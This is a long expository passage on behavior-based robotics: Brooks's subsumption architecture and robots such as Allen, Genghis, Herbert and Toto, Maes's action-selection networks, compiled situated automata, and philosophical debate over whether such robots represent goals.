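Brooks's subsumption architecture consists of many small *finite state machines*, devices that are always in one of a fixed set of states and move between them according to their inputs. Each machine has timers and registers, which hold short messages such as a number. A message that arrives on an input wire replaces the contents of a register. When a message arrives or a timer runs out, the machine can move to another state. In each state, the machine waits for an event, tests its registers to choose between two next states, or computes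 a value from its registers and sends it to a register or an output wire. Some machines receive sensor readings directly, and some send commands to motors.

The machines run in parallel, and the designer fixes the wires between them in advance. No machine can read another's registers. A later version of the programming language let machines share registers, but only within a small group that Brooks called a behavior. The design therefore has no place for a database like the one in the Procedural Reasoning System, which holds beliefs and goals that any plan can use. Brooks's group did, however, later spread a map across many behaviors in a robot called Toto. One part of the robot can affect another only by sending a message along a wire or by changing something in the world that the other part can sense.

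To add a layer, the designer connects new machines to the existing wires through inhibition or suppression. *Inhibition* blocks a machine's output wire for a short time after an inhibiting message arrives. *Suppression* acts on a machine's input, replacing the usual messages with its own, which the receiving machine treats as if it had come from the usual source.

Suppose a wire carries the command "turn left" from an obstacle detector to the steering. If a higher layer inhibits the detector's output, the command does not reach the steering. If the layer instead suppresses the steering's input, replacing the command with "turn right", the robot turns right. In both cases the detector keeps computing "turn left", and its commands reach the steering again as soon as the higher layer stops interfering.

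Each inhibiting or suppressing message works for two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so a higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. In earlier versions, a single message took control for a longer period that the designer specified, but the group came to prefer continuous messages. Unlike a BDI agent, which keeps its intentions by default, a subsumption robot drops a command almost at once unless a layer renews it. To make the robot persist in something, a designer has to arrange for the renewal, for example with a timer or by relying on a lasting condition in the world.

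One benefit of this arrangement is that if a higher layer stops working, its messages stop too, and the layers below regain control in less than a tenth of a second. A robot that loses the ability to explore can still wander without hitting anything, whereas a robot of the older kind that loses its planner has no plan to carry out. However, this protects only against faults that silence a layer. A layer that sends wrong commands at the full rate will stay in control.

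### Allen's three layers

Brooks's first robot, Allen, had sonar range sensors and odometry, which estimates a robot's movement from the turning of its wheels. A separate computer simulated the network of finite state machines. Allen had three layers of control.

| Layer | What it does | How it affects the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Treats every sonar echo as a push away from the object and moves the robot if the total push is large enough; a separate reflex halts the robot if something is right in front of it as it moves forward | There is no layer below |
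| Wander | Chooses a random heading about every ten seconds | Adds this heading to the pushes from obstacles and suppresses the avoid layer's direction with the result |
| Explore | Uses sonar to find a distant place, heads for it and checks progress by odometry | Suppresses the random heading with its own, which then goes into the same kind of sum |

With only the avoid layer running, Allen stayed in the middle of a room until someone came near and then moved away without bumping into anything. The layer's purpose is implicit, like a float valve's. The layer turns echoes into movements, and no part of it represents the outcome of avoiding a collision.

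The explore layer comes closer than the other two layers to having a represented goal, because it kept a desired heading and used it to correct the robot's movement. When obstacles pushed Allen off that heading, the lower layers did not signal the change, so the explore layer had to detect it from the odometry and send down corrections.

### One steering step

To illustrate the vector sum, suppose one obstacle is 1 meter in front of the robot and another is 2 meters to its left. An obstacle *d* meters away pushes the robot away with strength 1/*d*², and a higher layer adds an attraction of strength 1.5 straight ahead. Each influence has a rightward part and a forward part.

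| Influence | Strength | Rightward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 1 m ahead | 1/1² = 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Obstacle 2 m to the left | 1/2² = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Attraction ahead | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The robot's new heading is

arctan(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 27° to the right of straight ahead.

The robot turns partly away from both obstacles and still makes some progress forward. If someone removes the obstacle in front, the next sum is 0.25 to the right and 1.5 forward, and the heading changes to about 9 degrees. The robot has no plan to revise because it never stored one. In the same situation, Shakey could have continued with a detour it no longer needed until a sensing routine updated its model.

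The method also has a well-known weakness. If the left-hand obstacle is missing and the other is still directly ahead, its push directly opposes the attraction. The two cancel at a distance of about 82 centimeters, since 1/0.82² is roughly 1.5, and the robot stops even if it has plenty of room to go round. If the wander layer were in control, the robot would get a new random heading within about ten seconds and would probably get free, perhaps after several attempts. A robot with a map and a stored destination could compute a way round, but it would have to keep the map accurate.

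Brooks's group built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, to find out how little computation such a design needed. The complete three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Each car had three infrared sensors in front and one behind, all giving only yes-or-no readings. The top layer steered the car towards moving objects, and the bottom layer stopped it before it hit them, so the car followed them at a short distance.

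Neither layer stored a distance to keep. The engineers had tuned each sensor to respond at a certain range, which was much shorter for the center sensor than for the other two. The following distance therefore depended on the tuning of the sensors, much as the water level in a cistern depends on the length of the float's arm. The design produced this distance reliably, but anyone who wanted the car to stay farther back would have had to adjust the hardware.

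### Walking without a model of the body

Genghis was a six-legged robot that weighed about a kilogram and walked over rough ground. Different parts of its control network ran the separate motors on each leg, and each motor's controller passed on the messages it received without reconciling them. Genghis kept no central record of position and posture, even for a single leg. A conventional controller might have kept such a record for the whole robot, taken commands from a route planner, and used both to work out what each leg should do.

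The group added Genghis's abilities one after another. The robot first stood, then walked without using sensors. Later layers used force measurements to adapt the legs to uneven ground and to lift them over obstacles. An inclinometer, which measures tilt, switched off the adaptation to uneven ground when it was inappropriate, and whiskers helped the robot lift its feet in time. Finally, heat sensors made Genghis walk only when a person was present, and then follow that person by changing how far the legs on each side swung back.

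According to Brooks, each new layer left the existing network unchanged, so engineers could test the robot incrementally. They had a working robot at every stage, and if a new layer caused trouble, they knew the cause was either in that layer or in its connections to the others. By contrast, Brooks pointed out, a traditional robot does nothing until most of its modules are working together.

He also found these robots easy to debug, because an engineer could see at a glance how the robot was interacting with its surroundings. Finding out why a robot has gone wrong is harder, and Brooks remarked in *Intelligence Without Reason* that it can be hard to point to one event or place in the system as the reason for an action. Testing the lower layers on their own also does not establish that they will still work well when a new layer keeps interrupting them.

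Brooks believed that Genghis coped with rough ground because its control was distributed. That is plausible, but he did not compare Genghis with a centrally controlled robot that had the same legs and sensors. Genghis does show that walking and following a person, which look coordinated and purposeful, don't require a central record of the body or a stored destination.

### Herbert takes a soda can

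Herbert was a much more ambitious robot, with a task that people would normally describe in terms of a goal. It was supposed to wander round the laboratory's offices, find empty soda cans on people's desks, pick them up and take them back to a known place. Jonathan Connell programmed it, and his thesis, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989), describes more than 40 independent behaviors running on 24 small processors. Herbert had 30 infrared sensors to avoid obstacles, a laser range finder to detect can-shaped objects, and an arm with several simple sensors on its hand. Fifteen of the behaviors controlled the arm.

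Herbert's behaviors did not send messages to one another. Each received sensor input and sent motor commands to a network that resolved conflicts between commands. Even so, the robot could perform the steps of taking a can from a desk in the right order.

| What the sensors detect | What Herbert does |
|---|---|
| The laser finds a shape like a soda can | The wheels turn the robot until its arm is in line with the can, and then stop |
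| Sensors on the wheels register no motion | The arm begins to move and searches in front of the robot |
| Sensors on the hand find the can | The arm places the two fingers on either side of it |
| Something breaks an infrared beam between the fingers | The hand closes |
| The hand has grasped something | The arm retracts |

The can finder stopped the wheels in the right place, and the arm responded to the wheels stopping, without receiving any message about the can. The arm then moved the hand to where the can would break the beam, and the broken beam made the hand close, without a command from the arm. Each behavior left the world in a condition that set off the next, and no part of the robot kept track of how far the sequence had got.

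A person could therefore hand Herbert a can. The can broke the beam, the hand closed and the arm retracted, just as if Herbert had found the can on its own. Brooks called this opportunism and attributed it to Herbert's lack of internal expectations about what would happen next. This lack also helped the arm cope with many different cluttered desks, since it did not depend on a planned path to a can in a predicted position.

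The can-collecting BDI robot described earlier would not have taken advantage of the offer, because its library had no plan for being given a can. Its designer could easily add one, triggered by a can in the hand, but would have to think of the possibility first. Herbert handled the situation even though nobody had anticipated it.

Herbert could also respond in the wrong circumstances. The hand closed on whatever broke the beam, so it would presumably have closed on a pencil or somebody's finger as well as a can. Stopped wheels were the arm's signal to start searching, whether or not the robot was in front of a desk. Connell could reduce such errors by adding conditions to individual behaviors, but only if the sensor readings differed between the cases. When the readings were the same, Herbert could not distinguish the cases, because it had no memory of what it had just been doing. Connell's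 thesis discusses the limitations as well as the benefits of behaviors that are local, independent and *stateless*, meaning that they keep no record of the past.

In a visual tracking program from the same laboratory, simple parts worked together more successfully. One routine followed a moving patch in the camera image but often lost it. Another detected motion but produced many false signals, especially when the robot itself was moving. The program switched between the two whenever one failed, which let it reliably follow moving objects, including a black trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a gray notebook on a gray carpet. According to Brooks, the program contained no notion of an identifiable object, though anyone watching would have said the robot was following one.

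### What had been built and what was still a hope

In 1987 the evidence for this was limited. Brooks had run three layers on a physical robot and six in simulation, and he was planning about fourteen. The three layers had shown that a robot could move about safely among people in an ordinary room, which earlier robots could not do at a useful speed. The simulation suggested that more layers could work together, but simulated sensors have only the faults the programmer gives them, and Brooks insisted that ideas about intelligence needed testing on complete robots with real sensors.

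By 1990, Brooks had described eight abilities that his group added in succession to Genghis, a real robot. Herbert had 40 behaviors, but these were small units, many of them serving parts of a single arm movement, so the figure is not comparable with a count of layers. Brooks still listed among the unsolved problems how to get many behavior-generating modules, for instance more than a dozen, to cooperate productively. He also conceded that a designer who relies on useful behavior emerging from simple parts has no guarantee in advance that it will.

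Brooks thought his opponents were in a similar position. Their traditional programs showed sophisticated reasoning in very simple worlds, and they hoped the methods would carry over to complicated ones, just as he hoped that the methods behind his robots, which did simple things in complicated surroundings, would extend to sophisticated tasks. When people objected that his robots couldn't do some particular thing, he replied that it is unfair to deny an elephant any intelligence worth studying just because it does not play chess. This is a reasonable defense of research in progress, but it gives no evidence that the approach will reach the tasks in question. Brooks expected it to lead eventually to human-level intelligence, but accepted that only experiments could decide.

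Brooks also did not want to combine the two approaches. Around 1990, several researchers began to put symbolic reasoning on top of a reactive system, so that the lower part could deal with immediate events while the upper part planned. He thought this would improve performance a little but only delay the point at which the reasoning part's limitations appeared.

Herbert was the best available test of whether separate behaviors could complete a long errand. Its individual abilities were impressive. It avoided obstacles, followed walls, recognized objects like soda cans in real time and picked cans up from desks. But the robot as a whole was very unreliable, and as of 1998 there was no record of it completing a can-retrieval run without a fault.

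Part of the explanation may be that errors accumulate over a long sequence. If an errand has eight stages and each succeeds nine times out of ten, the errand succeeds only 43 percent of the time. If the robot can retry each failed stage once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 92 percent. Herbert could retry without storing a goal whenever its sensors could detect the failure. If the fingers missed the can, for example, nothing broke the beam and the arm could go on searching. A stored record of the errand would help most with failures the sensors could not detect, such as delivering a can to the wrong one of two similar rooms.

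The hardware is another possible explanation. Herbert's 8-bit processors were slow, and the links between them carried at most ten small packets per second. A robot with a central goal might have failed just as often on the same equipment, but nobody ran that comparison. Still, the strong examples of purposive competence from Brooks's laboratory are avoiding collisions, walking and following. Herbert showed that a robot could produce the right actions in the right order to fetch a can and bring it home without a stored goal, but not that it could do so dependably.

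## Goals without a central store: intermediate designs

Connell would have had to reprogram Herbert's behaviors to make it fetch something other than soda cans. A BDI robot is easier to redirect because its goal is an item in a database that a central program consults. Around 1990, other researchers built machines that worked towards stated goals without such a program. Pattie Maes at MIT made goals one of the inputs to a network of actions. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling at SRI wrote goals into a specification and compiled it into circuits. In Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric programmed in Brooks's laboratory, a destination was a pattern of activity spread across a map.

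### Maes's network of actions

Maes was dissatisfied both with planners, which were slow and driven entirely by goals, and with reactive systems, which were driven entirely by their sensors, had no notion of a goal and could not predict what their actions would lead to. Her algorithm in *How to Do the Right Thing* (1989) was meant to act as quickly as a reactive system while doing some prediction and planning. She titled a 1990 paper *Situated Agents Can Have Goals*.

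*Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) describes a network of *competence modules*, one for each thing the robot can do. Like an action in STRIPS, a module has a list of conditions, a list of facts it should make true and a list of facts it should make false. It also has a numerical activation level. A module is *executable* when all its conditions are true.

Activation enters from outside the network when a condition is true or a goal is active. Each true condition adds activation to the modules that require it, and each goal adds activation to the modules that would achieve it, in proportion to the goal's current strength. If the robot has already achieved a goal and should preserve it, that goal reduces the activation of any module that would undo it. The modules also affect one another through three kinds of link, which are determined by the modules' lists.

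| Link | When it is active | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | Module A is not executable, and B can make one of its missing conditions true | A raises B |
| Successor | Module A is executable, and it can make true a condition that B is missing | A raises B |
| Conflicter | B would undo a condition of A that is now true | A lowers B |

After each round of spreading, the robot performs the action of the most active module that is executable and above a threshold. That module's activation then returns to zero. If no module qualifies, the threshold falls by 10 percent and activation spreads again.

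### Sanding a board

Maes's own example was a robot that sands boards. A simplified version needs three modules.

| Module | Conditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICK-UP | Board within reach; hand empty | Board in hand | Board within reach; hand empty |
| SAND | Board in hand | Board sanded | Nothing |
| PUT-DOWN | Board in hand | Board within reach; hand empty | Board in hand |

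Suppose the board is within reach, the hand is empty and the goal is a sanded board, with strength 40. In each round, a module gains 10 for every true condition and 40 if it would achieve the goal. Each active link adds or subtracts half of the sending module's level in the previous round. Levels start at zero and cannot go negative, and the threshold starts at 50. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out a decay step that keeps total activation within bounds.

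| Round | Threshold | PICK-UP | SAND | PUT-DOWN | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 45 | 60 | 90 | 10 | PICK-UP |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 140 | 0 | SAND |

In round 1, PICK-UP gains 20 from its two true conditions and SAND gains 40 from the goal. SAND is not executable because the board is not in the robot's hand, so in round 2 it passes half of its 40 back to PICK-UP. This brings PICK-UP to 20 + 20 + 20 = 60, enough for the robot to pick up the board. SAND then becomes executable and reaches 90 + 10 + 40 = 140 in round 3. It also subtracts 45 from PUT-DOWN, which would take the board out of the robot's hand.

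The robot performs two actions in the right order without storing them as a plan. The order comes from activation flowing back from the goal and forward from the current situation. Maes regarded this as a form of planning, since the network takes a sequence's effects into account before the robot begins it.

"Board sanded" meets the definition of a represented goal because it stands for an outcome, has a strength that can change, and affects which action the robot chooses. The network has no central program that reads the goal and decides what to do about it. It selects among represented goals in a distributed way, which Brooks had also thought unnecessary.

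Giving this robot a new goal requires changing only an input, but the change may not take effect at once. Suppose that, just after round 2, the user replaces the sanding goal with the goal of an empty hand, also with strength 40. In round 3, PUT-DOWN gets 10 + 10 + 40 − 45 = 15. SAND still has 90 left over from the old goal and gains 10 from its condition, so the robot sands the board. It does not put the board down until the following round. Decay would narrow the gap between the two modules, and Maes counted some persistence as an advantage because it keeps the robot from abandoning a task at every small change. However, a user cannot cancel leftover activation by deleting a single item, as they could with a BDI agent's stored intention.

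How long it lasts depends on one of five numbers that the designer has to set. The others are the threshold and the weights given to goals, the current situation and conflicts. A higher threshold makes the network slower but lets activation spread further before the robot acts. Maes found these numbers difficult to choose by hand, partly because changing one altered the effect of the others. The network could also get stuck, either because no module could reach the threshold or because the same modules kept becoming active to no purpose.

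Maes therefore added a second network of nine modules that monitored the first and adjusted its settings. For example, one module lowered the threshold when the first network took longer to choose an action than the surroundings took to change. In several applications, Maes started with random settings, and the second network fairly quickly reached settings it no longer changed. This shows that the adjustments settled down, but it is weaker evidence that the robot then chose well, because the second network's own criteria determined when a choice counted as wrong.

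### Tyrrell's simulated animal

As a doctoral student at Edinburgh, Toby Tyrrell built a harder test, which he described in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993). In his simulated world, a small male animal has to find food and water, avoid predators and other dangers, keep clean, get back to its den by nightfall and mate. Its senses are unreliable, and it can do only one thing at a time. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies, so an animal that is good at only one of these tasks usually scores badly.

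Tyrrell tested five methods of choosing the animal's actions. He tuned each about the same amount and ran it some 6,600 times across four versions of the world, which differed in how well the animal could see, navigate and move.

| Method | How it chooses | Mean matings per life |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | Every need adds to or subtracts from the score of every relevant action, and the highest-scoring action wins | 8.31 |
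| Drives | The most urgent need wins and alone determines the action | 6.23 |
| Hierarchical decision structure | One branch wins at each level, from general needs down to single actions | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | Like drives, but an unmet need builds up over time like water in a tank | 2.71 |
| Maes | Activation spreads among modules | 0.25 |

Maes's network came last, averaging less than half a mating in every version of the world, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Tyrrell looked for the cause, because mistakes in his own 29-module version of the network might have produced the poor score.

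Tyrrell began with Maes's original rules for dividing activation. Under those rules, modules that could achieve the same goal shared its activation, so each got less than a module that was the only way to achieve some other goal. Tyrrell removed that division. He then found that a module serving two goals received the average of their activation when it should have received the sum, so he also stopped dividing by the number of inputs, except for activation coming from the current situation or through successor links.

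In Maes's network, hunger activated only the modules for eating, which passed activation back to the modules for finding food. The animal could eat cereal, fruit or prey, so the module for approaching food received activation from three eating modules and nearly always won, although all three served the same hunger. Dividing that activation by three would correct this. But the module for exploring also received activation from several others, and these served separate needs for food, water and a mate, so their activation should have been added. The modules had no information about which goal their activation came from, and no single rule was right in both cases.

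Tyrrell tried a compromise between dividing and not dividing, but the animal still often failed to eat food right in front of it. When hunger and thirst were about equal, it would leave the food and walk towards water. To see why, suppose the sanding robot also has the goal of turning off a lamp, with strength 40, and a module SWITCH-OFF whose only condition is already true. SWITCH-OFF gains 50 in every round. PICK-UP gains more each round, because it and the modules waiting for the board keep raising one another.

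| Round | SWITCH-OFF | PICK-UP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 150 | 130 |
| 4 | 200 | 250 |

With the original threshold of 50, the robot turns off the lamp in round 2. Raising the threshold to 220 should make the robot more thoughtful, but neither module then qualifies until round 4, and by then PICK-UP has overtaken SWITCH-OFF. The robot starts a two-step job when it could have achieved an equally important goal immediately. Tyrrell showed that in a simple network of this kind, the preparatory step overtakes the final one within five rounds, whatever weights the designer chooses.

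He stopped there because any further repair would have changed the basic design. He argued that the failure would recur in any agent with several goals and many available actions, but noted that Maes had reported good results on problems more like planning. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets*, a later attempt to extend the network to more sophisticated planning, also describes the original as fast, robust and flexible in unpredictable surroundings. An animal with a dozen needs faces this problem constantly, but a robot with one board to sand may never encounter it.

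The comparison also favored some methods over others. The winning method, by the roboticists Kenneth Rosenblatt and David Payton, scored zero in its basic form because the animal kept moving and never ate or mated. It won only after Tyrrell added penalties for actions whose benefits were distant or uncertain and wrote a new rule for combining preferences. He acknowledged that the original left many details open, whereas Maes had specified her network so precisely that he had less room to interpret it favorably.

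The winning method also has no central decision-maker, so the results are evidence against the way Maes's network passes activation from goals to actions, and much weaker evidence against doing without a central decision-maker. The winning method keeps every need active until the final choice of action, which allows compromises. An animal with food to the west and a hazard to the north can go west, whereas one that attends only to the hazard would run south and miss the food.

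A later experiment suggests that such compromises matter less than Tyrrell thought. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson used a program called Edmund to control the same simulated animal, and it outperformed the extended Rosenblatt and Payton method. Edmund checks all the animal's main needs in every cycle, then attends only to the most important one that calls for action. For that need it follows a prioritized list of steps, usually headed by a test of whether the task is complete. Ignoring the other needs loses information but makes the program simpler to design and helps the animal finish what it starts. The result favors an explicit order of priorities, though Bryson, like Tyrrell, was comparing her own method with someone else's.

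### Goals that disappear when the program is compiled

Rosenschein and Kaelbling wanted to let the programmer write down the goal while keeping it out of the running machine. Their robot was Flakey, which Georgeff and Lansky also used for the Procedural Reasoning System. According to Brooks, the programmer described the goals Flakey should try to satisfy and gave a formal account of how its sensors and motors related to the world. Software then worked out the consequences in advance and produced a network of logic gates and delay elements, with one part for perception and one for action. Feedback loops through the delay elements gave the network some memory, but it contained no sentences about goals.

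They called such a machine a *situated automaton*. Rosenschein argued that an observer could still describe its states in terms of knowledge. On this account, a wire that is on carries the information that a can is in the basket if the wire could be on only when a can is there. The wire's meaning depends on this reliable relation to the world, which the designer has to establish, so the wire needn't contain anything that resembles a sentence.

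Kaelbling's compiler GAPPS, short for "goals as parallel program specifications", produced the part of the network that controlled action. The programmer gave it a main goal and a set of *goal-reduction rules* for achieving a goal by acting or by pursuing a simpler goal. Two invented rules for the can-collecting robot, in ordinary words, can illustrate the method.

| Goal | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Achieve: can in basket | If the can is in the basket, do nothing. If the robot is holding the can, DROP it in the basket. Otherwise achieve: holding can |
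| Achieve: holding can | If the can is within reach, GRASP it. Otherwise APPROACH it |

The compiler replaces the subgoal in the first rule with the contents of the second, so that only conditions and actions are left. Let B mean that the can is in the basket, H that the robot is holding it and R that it is within reach. The result is three formulas, in which ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and":

DROP = ¬B ∧ H

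GRASP = ¬B ∧ ¬H ∧ R

APPROACH = ¬B ∧ ¬H ∧ ¬R

A few gates can compute all three formulas on every clock tick. The circuit has a wire that indicates whether the can is in the basket, but nothing in it marks this as the desired outcome. The goal remains in the programmer's specification, and deleting that file after compilation would not change the robot's behavior. In the terms used here, the running circuit has an implicit purpose, although its designer stated that purpose exactly.

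The circuit can also recover from some failures without a stored goal, which limits Georgeff's argument that a system must store its goals to recover from failure. If the can slips out of the robot's hand, H becomes false and the circuit switches from DROP to GRASP or APPROACH on the next tick. It can do this because the compiler had already used the goal to determine what to do in every case. Schoppers's universal plans work on a similar principle. Georgeff's argument still applies to failures that the rules do not cover. If a closed door keeps the robot from the can, these formulas will keep producing APPROACH, whereas a BDI agent could look in its plan library for another way to reach the same goal, if somebody had supplied one.

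Compiling everything in advance has other drawbacks. Rosenschein and Kaelbling could produce programs that were provably correct and ran in real time, but the proofs depended on their models of the sensors and motors. If B is sometimes on when the basket is empty, the robot will stop too early despite the proof. Brooks also suspected that compilation would become too demanding as programs grew. Suppose each goal compiles into four cases, as the one above does, and the compiler has to choose an action for every combination. Two goals then produce up to 16 combinations, and ten goals up to 4¹⁰, or just over a million. A good compiler could merge many of these, but it would have to work out which were safe to merge.

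Changing the goal means changing the specification and compiling it again, which may alter gates throughout the circuit. A designer who expected to switch between cans and bottles could compile both jobs and add an input wire to select one. A user could then switch jobs by changing that input, but only between those two.

### Toto's map

Mataric's robot Toto chose its route in a similarly distributed way, but a user could change its destination while it was running. It had a compass and a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Its lower layers let it wander without collisions and follow walls and corridors. Other behaviors used the sensor readings to recognize landmarks, such as walls, corridors and cluttered areas.

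Brooks describes the map as a collection of identical behaviors that initially stood for nothing. When Toto recognized a new landmark, an unused behavior came to stand for it. Links then became active between the behaviors for neighboring landmarks. As the robot moved, the behavior that best matched its current location became more active, so the network recorded where Toto was as well as how places were connected. Each place was a small group of running finite state machines, and no separate program read the map.

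To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed one of a few buttons on the robot. This spread activation from the destination to its neighbors, then to their neighbors, and so on. The spreading continued throughout the journey, and the activity around Toto's current place always directed it to the next one. No part of Toto contained a list of the places it would pass through.

Suppose that five places, A to E, form a ring, so that A is next to both B and E. Pressing a button gives D an activation of 16, and the level halves at each link, so C and E have 8 and B has 4. From A, the robot heads for E, the more active of A's two neighbors, and then for D. If somebody closes the passage between A and E and the link between them becomes inactive, the robot goes through B and C instead, because B is A's only remaining neighbor. If somebody carries the robot to C, it only needs to recognize where it is,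 because D is the most active place next to C. A stored route of A, E, D would be useless in both cases. The activation levels are invented, but the example shows how directions stored at each place can replace a single route.

Toto improved as Mataric added to the network. The first version could build a map and use it to find its way. She next added expectations about which landmark should follow which, so that Toto could work out where it was after getting lost. A rough estimate of position, based on compass readings over time, then helped it distinguish places that looked alike. Brooks took the results as evidence that distributed maps would work on a larger scale, but he gives no success rates and does not compare Toto with a robot that used an ordinary map. The number of places Toto could map was also limited, because a network of this kind cannot create new machines while running,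 so the designer has to build in enough spare behaviors.

Toto's destination was in the pattern of activity, which was strongest at the chosen place and weaker farther away. Pressing another button moved the peak without changing the map, the links or the lower layers, which is retargeting in the full sense. Toto could even be sent to places it had discovered itself, whereas the designer of the compiled can collector would have had to anticipate every job. But the buttons could only send Toto to a place. Collecting a can there would have required new behaviors.

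## Does a behavior-based robot really lack a goal?

Toto is an awkward case for the view that robots need no represented goals, because it came from Brooks's own laboratory and a user could change its destination by pressing a button. In a 1991 paper, Brooks repeated that he rejected explicit representations of goals, but he also wrote that Toto had demonstrated, among other things, that such systems "can have goals". He added that they can also make plans and have expectations without central, manipulable or symbolic representations.

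The two statements are consistent if an explicit goal is something like a sentence in a database that a central program can read and edit. Toto had nothing of that kind, and its map was the sort of partial model Brooks accepted, in which each layer keeps only the information it needs. But when several destinations were active at once, Toto headed for the nearest. This looks very much like distributed selection among goals, which Brooks had said in 1987 that a robot could do without. Whether his robots lacked goals therefore depends on what it takes for a machine to represent a goal.

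### Purposes that observers ascribe

On one view, whether a robot has a goal need not depend on what is inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that people may ascribe goals to anything whose behavior they can reliably predict by doing so. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), he calls this adopting the *intentional stance*. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. Someone playing a chess computer can't follow the currents in its circuits and probably doesn't know its program, but she can still predict that it will take an undefended queen, because a player who wanted to win would do that.

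The stance works quite well for Herbert. A visitor who knew only that the robot fetched soda cans could predict that it would approach a can, grip it and carry it away, even on desks and in rooms she had never seen. Predicting this from Herbert's 40 behaviors would take far longer and would usually give the same result.

People may also describe very simple machines this way. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined carts with two light sensors in front and a motor for each rear wheel. Each wheel turns at the speed of the signal it receives. Suppose a lamp ahead and to the left produces a signal of 3 in the left sensor and 1 in the right. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the cart swings right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster and the cart swings towards the lamp, speeding up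 as it gets closer. The first cart looks timid and the second aggressive, but they differ only in their wiring. Braitenberg concluded that people who watch a machine from outside tend to overestimate how complicated it is inside.

Brooks made the same observation about Herbert, which seemed to plan paths and build maps but did neither. It found its way home by following rules such as turning left after passing southbound through a door. Herbert used one set of rules when its hand was empty and another when something held its fingers apart. Connell had chosen the sets so that the second would usually take the robot back the way it had come. An observer who thought Herbert had a map would expect it to find a detour if somebody shut one of those doors. Its design gave it no way to do that, so the intentional stance would probably give the wrong prediction here.

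The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a different difficulty in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. We can say that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but we can also say that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. That single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so we don't need to mention 68 degrees as a goal. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a forum post, applies similar reasoning to an imaginary robot. People may say that it is trying to minimize the amount of blue in the world, but its program only finds blue things and shoots them with a laser.

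By Bennett's reasoning, talk of a goal is most useful where one goal summarizes the work of many mechanisms. That makes Herbert a better candidate for such talk than the thermostat, even though the thermostat has a dial set to the desired temperature and Herbert has nothing comparable. The intentional stance is a good guide to purposive competence, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to make Herbert fetch bottles, because it doesn't identify what to change.

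### Symbols without goals

Others found symbols in the robots, though Brooks said he had removed them. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defended the symbol system hypothesis, which Herbert Simon had helped originate. They define a symbol as a pattern that a system can distinguish from other patterns and that denotes something, such as an object or a movement. A symbol needn't be a word, and nobody has to be conscious of it.

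Allen easily meets this definition. In Vera and Simon's view, it turns sonar readings into symbols and processes them to select a movement, and they call Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". Brooks had said that the messages in his robots were just small numbers whose meaning depended on the design of the sender and the receiver. This hardly rebuts Vera and Simon, because they also think that symbols get their meaning from the processes connecting them to sensors and muscles.

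Vera and Simon also claim that action cannot be purposive without some internal representation of a goal and of how it relates to the situation and the action. But the simplest representation they describe is a single rule linking a symbol for a situation to a symbol for a response. "If something breaks the beam, close the hand" is such a rule, and it contains no symbol for an outcome. Herbert could therefore contain many symbols in their sense and still not represent a goal.

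Their discussion of the Tower of Hanoi is more helpful. In this puzzle, a player moves a pile of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One program that solves it keeps a stack of subgoals in memory. A second has no stack and checks the pegs before each move. It finds the largest disk not yet on the goal peg. If other disks are in the way, its new goal is to move the largest of them to the remaining peg. It repeats this until it reaches a disk it can move. With three disks on peg A, numbered from smallest to largest, and C as the goal peg, it begins as follows.

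| Move | Largest disk not on C | What is in the way | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disk 3 | Disk 2, which has disk 1 on top of it | Moves disk 1 to C |
| 2 | Disk 3 | Disk 2 | Moves disk 2 to B |
| 3 | Disk 3 | Disk 1, on the goal peg | Moves disk 1 to B |
| 4 | Disk 3 | Nothing | Moves disk 3 to C |

If somebody puts disk 1 back on A after the first move, the program again finds it in the way and moves it. According to Vera and Simon, beginners often use a version of this method and shift towards planning with whole piles as they get better.

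The second program treats the world as its own best model, as Brooks recommended, but it still stores which peg is the goal peg. If a user changes the stored goal peg from C to B, the same rules will build the pile on B. So a machine can lack a model of the world, and even a memory of its own subgoals, and still have a represented goal.

The journal published several replies in the same issue, including Agre's *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993) and Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Clancey's reply (1993), also titled *Situated Action*, objects that "symbol system" now covers vending machines, expert systems, cats and people, so the term is of little use to a robot designer. Clancey also distinguishes a scientist's interpretation of a structure from an interpretation by the system that contains it. A biologist can read DNA as a code, for example, but the organism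 carrying it doesn't read it as meaning anything. Likewise, an engineer who can interpret a number in Allen's circuits has not shown that the number means anything to Allen.

The complaint about vagueness is fair. The demand that a robot interpret its own symbols is harder to use in this dispute, because a BDI agent might not meet it either.

### What Brooks took out

Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that a BDI agent would not really have a goal. He starts with Peter Wallis's short description of an agent that chooses a plan that could satisfy one of its goals, activates it, and then has an intention. Müller rewrites this to say that when something we call a plan has a property we call being activated, we say that the system has an intention. He compares such labels to the Weather Rock, which hangs outside a club in Australia beside a sign explaining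 that when the rock is wet it is raining, and when it swings it is windy. The rock carries information about the weather, but it represents the weather only for people who use it that way.

Müller thinks that neither Brooks's robots nor traditional programs have representations, and that they differ only in architecture, because Brooks removed central control. A number in a memory register looks like a representation to a programmer, while the setting of a logic gate does not, but this doesn't affect how the machine works.

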